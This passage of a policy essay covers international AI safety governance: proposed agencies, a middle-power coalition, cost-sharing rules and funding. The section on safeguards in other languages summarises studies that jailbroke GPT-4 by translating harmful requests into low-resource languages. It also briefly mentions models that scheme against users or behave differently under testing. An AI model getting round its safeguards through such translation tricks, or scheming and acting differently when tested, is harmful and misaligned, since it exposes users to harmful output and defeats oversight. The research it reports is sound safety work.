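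The project would address the undersupply of safety research, and if alignment methods are best-shot goods, a single well-equipped centre might find something that 20 small national programmes would miss. But a government could cut its contribution and still read the project's papers, since safety researchers can do much of their work at home. A country that wants to use CERN's particle accelerator, by contrast, has to help pay for it.

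Ho and colleagues also warned that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them, and that developers might refuse access to their models for fear of leaks. The project would struggle to avoid the second problem by building its own models. CERN costs its members roughly $1.5 billion a year, and a project on that budget could hardly train new frontier models every year and still pay for research. It would depend on a few companies to grant access voluntarily, or on governments that could compel them to.

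In May 2023, three leaders of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The agency would inspect the most advanced projects, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. The UN Secretary-General expressed interest in the idea the following month, but in 2024 his advisory body did not recommend creating such an agency.

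An AI agency would have a harder job than the IAEA. Nuclear inspectors count and measure material that is scarce and difficult to make, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in minutes. AI inspectors would have to look at chips and data centres, using verification methods that are still immature. An agency can also exist for years before it has much to enforce. The IAEA opened in 1957, but most countries accepted inspection of all their nuclear material only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

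*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an agency that would inspect governments instead of companies and certify that each country's regulators enforce agreed minimum standards. Members would refuse to import goods that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and might stop selling them chips. The UN's aviation agency audits national regulators in a similar way. The proposed agency would need far fewer inspectors than a body that visited every developer.

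A coalition of middle powers, meaning rich countries with few frontier AI developers, could act without waiting for the United States or China. Under this proposal, members would admit a model to their markets only after it had passed common tests. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce about 30 per cent of world output, more than the United States.

Countries' leverage over developers would depend on acting together. Suppose a developer can earn a profit of 5 in each of six countries, and preparing a model for a country's safety tests costs 8. If only one country demands tests, the developer will leave that market and give up 5. If all six accept the same test, it can spend 8 to keep 30. Even if two countries drop out, the developer will comply because it has 20 at stake. If each country requires a different test, the developer would have to spend 48 to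 keep 30, so it would leave all six markets.

The developer has less reason to comply if the coalition asks for something that costs far more than a test, such as a six-month delay while competitors sell elsewhere. A coalition member could also get the product first by quietly admitting an untested model. The developer's home government may retaliate. In 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. And a coalition can't keep out a model that people can download.

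Trade restrictions have worked for another global public good, the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, members stopped trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, and every country eventually joined. Joining was fairly cheap because industry was already close to having affordable substitutes. An AI developer can also pass an ordinary safety test cheaply, but if a powerful model fails, there may be no affordable substitute for it.

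| Proposal | What it would share | What it would keep back or keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Joint research project | Most of its findings | Model weights and dangerous results |
| International agency | Standards, and verdicts on who meets them | Inspectors' confidential findings and, in the certification version, trade with uncertified countries |
| Middle-power coalition | Testing methods, so that developers can prepare | Untested models |

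The joint project relies mainly on open sharing. The middle-power coalition relies mainly on excluding products, but it could publish everything it learned from testing them. A government can withhold market access, so it can offer it in exchange for safety, which no government can withhold from anyone. An agency would rely on both sharing and exclusion. To be useful, it would have to tell the whole world whether a country complied, but to enter a data centre, it would have to promise to keep most of what it saw there confidential.

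### When overlap helps

A government could now spend much of its year on AI meetings, including those of the panels, the Dialogue, the summits, the OECD's programmes, the Network and, for the US and China, their incident channel. WAICO is not part of any existing structure. It operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although one of its stated purposes is to support the UN.

Whether another scientific body is wasteful depends on what it produces. Comparing two surveys of the evidence can reveal mistakes in either, and a government that distrusts one group of authors may accept the same finding from another. The UN panel could also continue part of the work if political changes led Britain to stop supporting the International AI Safety Report.

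These benefits depend on the groups working independently, but the groups are closely connected. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, which takes many of its proposals from the report. The same warning in all three is therefore somewhat stronger evidence than one expert opinion, but much weaker than three independent ones. A mistake in the report could also easily pass into the work of the other two.

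The overlap also takes up experts' time. Few people can assess frontier models, and those who draft three reports a year have less time to fill the research gaps identified in them. The groups could divide the field more clearly. The International AI Safety Report could cover technical risks, and the UN panel could cite it on those and concentrate on effects in countries that the technical literature neglects. Bengio's double role makes agreement between the two less informative, but it would make this division easy to arrange.

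Rival technical standards would do more damage than rival surveys, because a second version of a common definition or scoring method makes both versions less useful. If WAICO harmonises its members' standards with each other but not with those of the Network or the established international standards bodies, results from Jakarta and Tokyo will be harder to compare than before. Kenya is well placed to notice such a conflict because it belongs to both WAICO and the Network.

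The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at the University of Cambridge, recommends dividing the work by subject. Drawing on 714 documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO, it argues that countries will get further through practical cooperation in specific domains than by first agreeing on broad principles. On that view, having many bodies is not a problem as long as each has its own job. However, most existing AI bodies have defined themselves by their membership, and their subjects overlap.

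No body has both the Chinese and American governments as committed members. China's government supports the International AI Safety Report and leads WAICO, but does not take part in the Network. The American government takes part in the Network, but has opposed the UN panel and stayed out of WAICO. Chinese and American scientists do meet on the UN panel and in Singapore, so at present these are better channels for safety knowledge than any organisation of states that deals with AI testing.

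### Whether panels change national rules

A panel's report may influence a law without any record of it, so the best evidence comes from documented cases, such as Britain's net zero target. In October 2018 the IPCC published a report on what it would take to limit global warming to 1.5°C. A week later the British government asked its statutory climate advisers whether the country should adopt a stricter target. They recommended net zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament made that target law in June 2019.

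The IPCC's findings reached British law that quickly because Britain already had a Climate Change Act, a target to amend and an expert committee whose advice the government had to answer. Large protests in the spring of 2019 also helped. Most countries have no comparable committee for AI. Even with the IPCC's reports, governments agreed on the evidence long before they agreed on who should act on it, and global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990, when the first report appeared.

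For AI, the influence of an international scientific report on legislation is easiest to trace in California. The expert report that influenced SB 53 cited the International AI Safety Report's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, which helped the Californian experts organise the subject. State politicians decided what the law would require, and its definition of a catastrophic risk, an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, does not come from the international report.

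Experts also spread ideas by working for more than one body. While Bengio was leading the International AI Safety Report, he chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. If the code resembles the report, that may be because officials read the report or because Bengio worked on both. Political scientists associate the spread of ideas through shared experts with emulation.

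The UN panel is too new for a fair test of its influence. Its first report came out in the same month that Illinois enacted its frontier AI law, after the legislature had written the law. Researchers could prepare a better test by recording now what each country's draft rules contain, before the panel's comprehensive report appears in 2027. If the panel then draws attention to a specific gap, such as models that behave differently when they detect a test, and countries with no experts of their own begin to address it in their rules, that would be good evidence of influence, unlike general praise for the panel in ministers' speeches.

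## Who pays and who decides

Any government can read the UN panel's reports for free, but someone has to pay for the research behind them and for the officials who act on them. Calling AI safety a global public good doesn't settle who should pay. Samuelson's condition determines how large a safety budget should be, but not how countries should divide the cost. Countries may also disagree about which harms the money should prevent.

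### Four ways to split the bill

Suppose three countries together need a safety budget of 100. A frontier state has a national income of 6,000 and uses 90 per cent of the computing power that goes into training frontier models. A wealthy adopter has an income of 3,800 and uses the other 10 per cent. A poor adopter has an income of 200 and trains no frontier models. Each country benefits from the budget in proportion to its income.

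What they would pay voluntarily also depends on how useful each extra unit of spending is. Assume that once they have spent Q, one more unit is worth 2 − Q/100 to the three of them together. At Q = 100 that comes to 1, exactly what the unit costs, so 100 is the efficient budget. The frontier state gets 60 per cent of the benefit, so it stops paying when

0.6 × (2 − Q/100) = 1, so Q ≈ 33

The wealthy adopter gets 38 per cent of the benefit. Even the first unit would be worth only 0.76 to it, so it pays nothing. The poor adopter pays nothing either. The table shows what each country pays under four rules, with the share of its national income in brackets.

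| Rule | Frontier state | Wealthy adopter | Poor adopter | Total raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33 (0.6%) | 33 (0.9%) | 33 (17%) | 100 |
| Ability to pay | 60 (1%) | 38 (1%) | 2 (1%) | 100 |
| Responsibility for the risk | 90 (1.5%) | 10 (0.3%) | 0 | 100 |
| Voluntary contributions | 33 (0.6%) | 0 | 0 | 33 |

Equal shares would take a sixth of the poor country's income, so they make sense only among countries of similar wealth. The United Nations divides its regular budget largely by ability to pay. It bases each country's share on national income, gives poor countries a discount and caps each share at 22 per cent. Only the United States benefits from the cap.

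Charging by responsibility seems fair, but the bills depend on how countries measure responsibility. Suppose they assign half of it to those who train AI and half to those who use it, and use is split 55, 40 and 5. The bills are then 72.5, 25 and 2.5, and the poor adopter pays more than it would if bills were based on ability to pay. Computing power is also a crude measure of risk, because a careful developer would pay as much as a reckless one that used the same amount.

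Voluntary contributions raise only a third of the efficient budget. Real donors may give more because they care about their reputation or about people in other countries. A mix of rules is probably best, with frontier states paying for research on frontier risks and all richer countries helping poorer ones test and supervise the systems they use.

### The money so far

Almost all international funding for AI safety is voluntary. The British institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, in July 2025 with over £15 million. Its post *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The other funders include the Canadian and Australian institutes, Anthropic, Microsoft and several philanthropies.

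The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and chose 60. This suggests that a lack of money limits alignment research more than a lack of willing researchers does, though some of the rejected projects may not have been worth funding. The UK AI Security Institute planned another round for the summer of 2026, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely. It also lists £27 million as the amount awarded, whereas the earlier post listed it as the total available.

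Four leading developers and several philanthropic donors set up the smaller AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with just over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. In December 2025 the fund announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total, for work such as detecting AI agents that scheme against their users and testing whether models help with biological attacks. All the recipients named in Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* seem to be in the United States, Britain or Canada.

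National institutes have more to spend. Mint's *The UK has already built the watchdog*, an opinion column, puts the British institute's budget at about £66 million a year and the American institute's at $10 million. In October 2026 the British government promised its institute a further £120 million (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Other countries benefit when these institutes publish what they learn, but each institute answers to its own government.

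In July 2026 Xi Jinping promised that China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Spread evenly over about 130 developing countries, that would be seven or eight places per country each year. The pledge covers AI in general, so how much it does for safety will depend on what the courses teach.

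The largest sum is the $3 billion that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants for a fund to build AI capacity in developing countries, and it is still only a target. UN News reports that he described it as less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. He brought up the fund again on 23 November 2026 at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. The hosts' closing declaration named no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

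| Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million since July 2025 | Alignment research |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million since October 2023 | Independent research on frontier models |
| British institute | About £66 million a year, plus £120 million promised | Testing and research |
| American institute | About $10 million a year | Testing and standards |
| China's pledge | 5,000 places over five years | AI training for developing countries |
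| Proposed UN fund | $3 billion target | AI capacity in developing countries |

Investors put $258.7 billion of venture capital into AI in 2025, according to OECD figures in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026). That is about 7,000 times the Alignment Project's total funding. The comparison excludes developers' own safety spending, but other countries can't count on seeing the results of that work.

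### Paying for votes

Donors usually want a say in how others spend their money. In the three-country example, if countries paid according to their responsibility for the risk and votes followed contributions, the frontier state would have 90 per cent of the votes and would decide what to do about a risk it had mostly created.

The ozone treaty's fund avoids this problem because neither donors nor recipients can decide alone. Richer countries pay the extra costs that developing countries face in giving up harmful chemicals, but each group holds seven of the 14 seats on the committee that approves projects. A proposal put to a vote needs two-thirds of the members present and a majority within each group.

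The existing AI funds give recipients no comparable power. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has managed the AI Safety Fund directly since the previous administrator announced its own closure in June 2025. The fund's grants may all be sensible, but researchers who want to publish unfavorable findings about a leading model might prefer not to depend on its developer for money. In the Alignment Project, outside experts and a moderation board assess proposals, which gives some protection from company influence.

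Guterres said that 111 countries at the Geneva dialogue in July had never before taken part in a debate on AI. At Bridgetown he gave governments a year to develop a common framework for AI risks, with independent testing and compatible national rules. Their agreement would not be enough unless the main AI powers joined, and the head of the American delegation had said at a summit in New Delhi that February, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, 2026).

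Small countries can also set terms when they buy AI systems. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants any government that buys an AI system to have the right to switch it off, as a condition of the purchase. Governments can ask for this without a treaty, though a developer could refuse such terms to a country like Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people.

### When everyone is responsible

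The Bridgetown declaration shows how the language of shared responsibility can let the leading companies and states avoid accountability. It urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). But it didn't say how much each should invest, so none of them will have broken a commitment if the money doesn't arrive.

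Countries can share the benefits of a public good while only a few companies pay for it. The international funds that compensate victims of oil spills from tankers raise their money from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea, while coastal villages pay nothing. Governments could similarly charge AI developers for each large training run and spend the money on safety research.

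Developers could also pay for the harm they cause. Mottley agreed that a laboratory should be liable if its AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, but a company can't fully pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, and compensation comes only after the damage. A levy can fund prevention, so liability and a levy work best together.

Blomquist and colleagues suggest building safety rules at the national and regional level first, partly to keep it clear who is responsible. Nuclear, aviation and food safety rules all developed this way before international standards did. The approach suits a levy, which one government could impose on its own developers without waiting for a treaty. It works less well for a danger that spreads abroad before any national regulator has dealt with it.

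### Development and the lesson of climate policy

Rules written by rich countries can slow development elsewhere. If every medical AI tool must be audited, for example, a large American company may be able to afford it but a start-up in Kampala may not. Restrictions on downloadable models could do more damage. The UN panel's second thematic brief recommends adapting such models as one of the cheaper routes to AI capacity (Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026)). A government that can't afford to train its own model would lose most if downloadable ones became unavailable.

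Climate negotiators faced a similar objection from countries that feared emission limits would stop them from industrialising. In response, the UN climate convention of 1992 adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country must help to protect the climate but richer ones must do more. Based on this principle, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets only for richer countries.

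The principle brought poorer countries into the agreement, but the fixed division soon caused problems. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. China became the largest emitter in the following decade but still had no target under the protocol. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country set its own target instead. Rich countries had also promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but did not reach that figure until 2022.

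AI rules could keep the principle without the fixed list by basing each country's duties on its activities. A country would take on the duties of a frontier state when one of its companies trained a sufficiently powerful model, and a country that only used AI would have lighter duties. This would protect the start-up in Kampala from rules meant for OpenAI. It would not settle the dispute over downloadable models, because a dangerous model can do the same damage whoever downloads it.

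Past responsibility also matters less in AI than in climate policy. Carbon dioxide emitted a century ago is still warming the planet, while the risk from AI comes mostly from systems that people are building or using now. A country that led AI research in 2015 but has since fallen behind has little reason to pay more because of its earlier lead. Rich countries' wealth and the benefits they get from AI today are better reasons for them to pay more.

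### What the vaccines showed

Free knowledge is of little use to a country that lacks the means to apply it. Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna had designed a vaccine within days. But rich countries bought most of the early doses. COVAX, the international scheme to share vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than one billion. By then, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

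Weaker patent protection was not enough to close the gap. In October 2020, Moderna said it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic. Afrigen, a South African company in a programme backed by the World Health Organization, copied the vaccine in its laboratory from published information, but only in early 2022 and without Moderna's help. It still had to work out how to manufacture the vaccine on a large scale. Blomquist and colleagues cite the vaccine experience to argue more broadly that the public-good framework concentrates on fixing markets and can distract from unequal access.

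In one respect, AI safeguards are easier to distribute than vaccines, because a developer that builds a safeguard into its chatbot can protect users in every country at once, without a factory or a trained official in any of them. But a country needs its own capacity to check whether the safeguard works there, adapt it, or respond when it fails.

Many countries lack that capacity. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) reports that 59 per cent of UN members had no national AI strategy in 2024, and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had none. It sorts countries into five tiers, from those with unreliable internet connections and almost no AI specialists to those that build foundation models. In the bottom two tiers, investors usually can't expect enough profit to pay for computing power, so the money has to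 come from taxes, charity or aid. High-income countries also have 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

Training helps only if people have the means to use it afterwards. A Kenyan official who learns in Shanghai how to test chatbots still needs access to the models, computers to run the tests and a job where they can use the results. Governments could meet some of these needs together. UN-supported centres in five regions already cooperate on AI training, and participants at Bridgetown proposed that neighbouring countries share pools of specialised AI chips. Xinhua reports that the UN panel considers data the most reusable investment and the least funded.

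In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that the UN's reliance on private investment could make poorer countries more dependent on the firms that already dominate AI. A regulator trained and equipped by one supplier may find it hard to judge that supplier's products. But a poor country that refuses help from large companies may have no regulatory capacity at all, so it is probably better to accept the help with conditions, such as the right to use the equipment to test any company's models.

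### Safeguards in other languages

Tests in different languages show that safety protocols often benefit some users more than others, although Blomquist and colleagues write in their table of possible framings that "safety protocols benefit all users equally".

In a 2023 study, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach machine-translated 520 harmful requests from English into 12 other languages. They gave the translations to OpenAI's GPT-4, translated its answers back into English and judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives results for English and for the four languages with the least training data.

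| Language of the request | Requests that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| English | 1% |
| Guarani | 16% |
| Hmong | 29% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% |
| Zulu | 53% |
| Any of the four, if the attacker tries them all | 79% |

People who are not trying to break a safeguard can also get less protection in some languages. Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 unsafe prompts into nine languages. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to give harmful answers in languages with little training data, such as Bengali and Swahili, as in those with a lot.

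These models are now old, and the gap may have narrowed. The Network's 2025 language test found only modest differences overall, but it covered ten languages, most of them with far more speakers than Guarani or Hmong. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that the UN panel's brief of November 2026 still found safeguards easier to bypass in some languages with little data.

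A model can also cause harm by misunderstanding a language, even if its safeguards work. Digital Trends, summarising a report by the news site Rest of World, gives examples from machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. One system confused smallpox with syphilis, and "intravenous antibiotics" became "intravenous insecticides". In speech recognition, leading systems have error rates below 6 per cent in English and above 60 per cent in Yoruba, according to Gates Foundation figures quoted by Khaleej Times.

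A safeguard trained in English is still non-rival, but not everyone benefits from it equally. A country that pays its share of a global safety budget could reasonably object if most of the money is spent on tests in English. Test questions written with native speakers of its languages would show whether the safeguards it helped pay for work for its people.

Rich countries have a selfish reason to fix some of these failures. An attacker in London can translate a request into Zulu for free, so a safeguard that fails in Zulu also puts people in Britain at risk. A mistranslated prescription in Tigrinya, however, harms mainly Tigrinya speakers. Foreign governments have little to gain from preventing such errors, and companies may earn too little in Tigrinya to pay for the work, so it is likely to need public money or aid.
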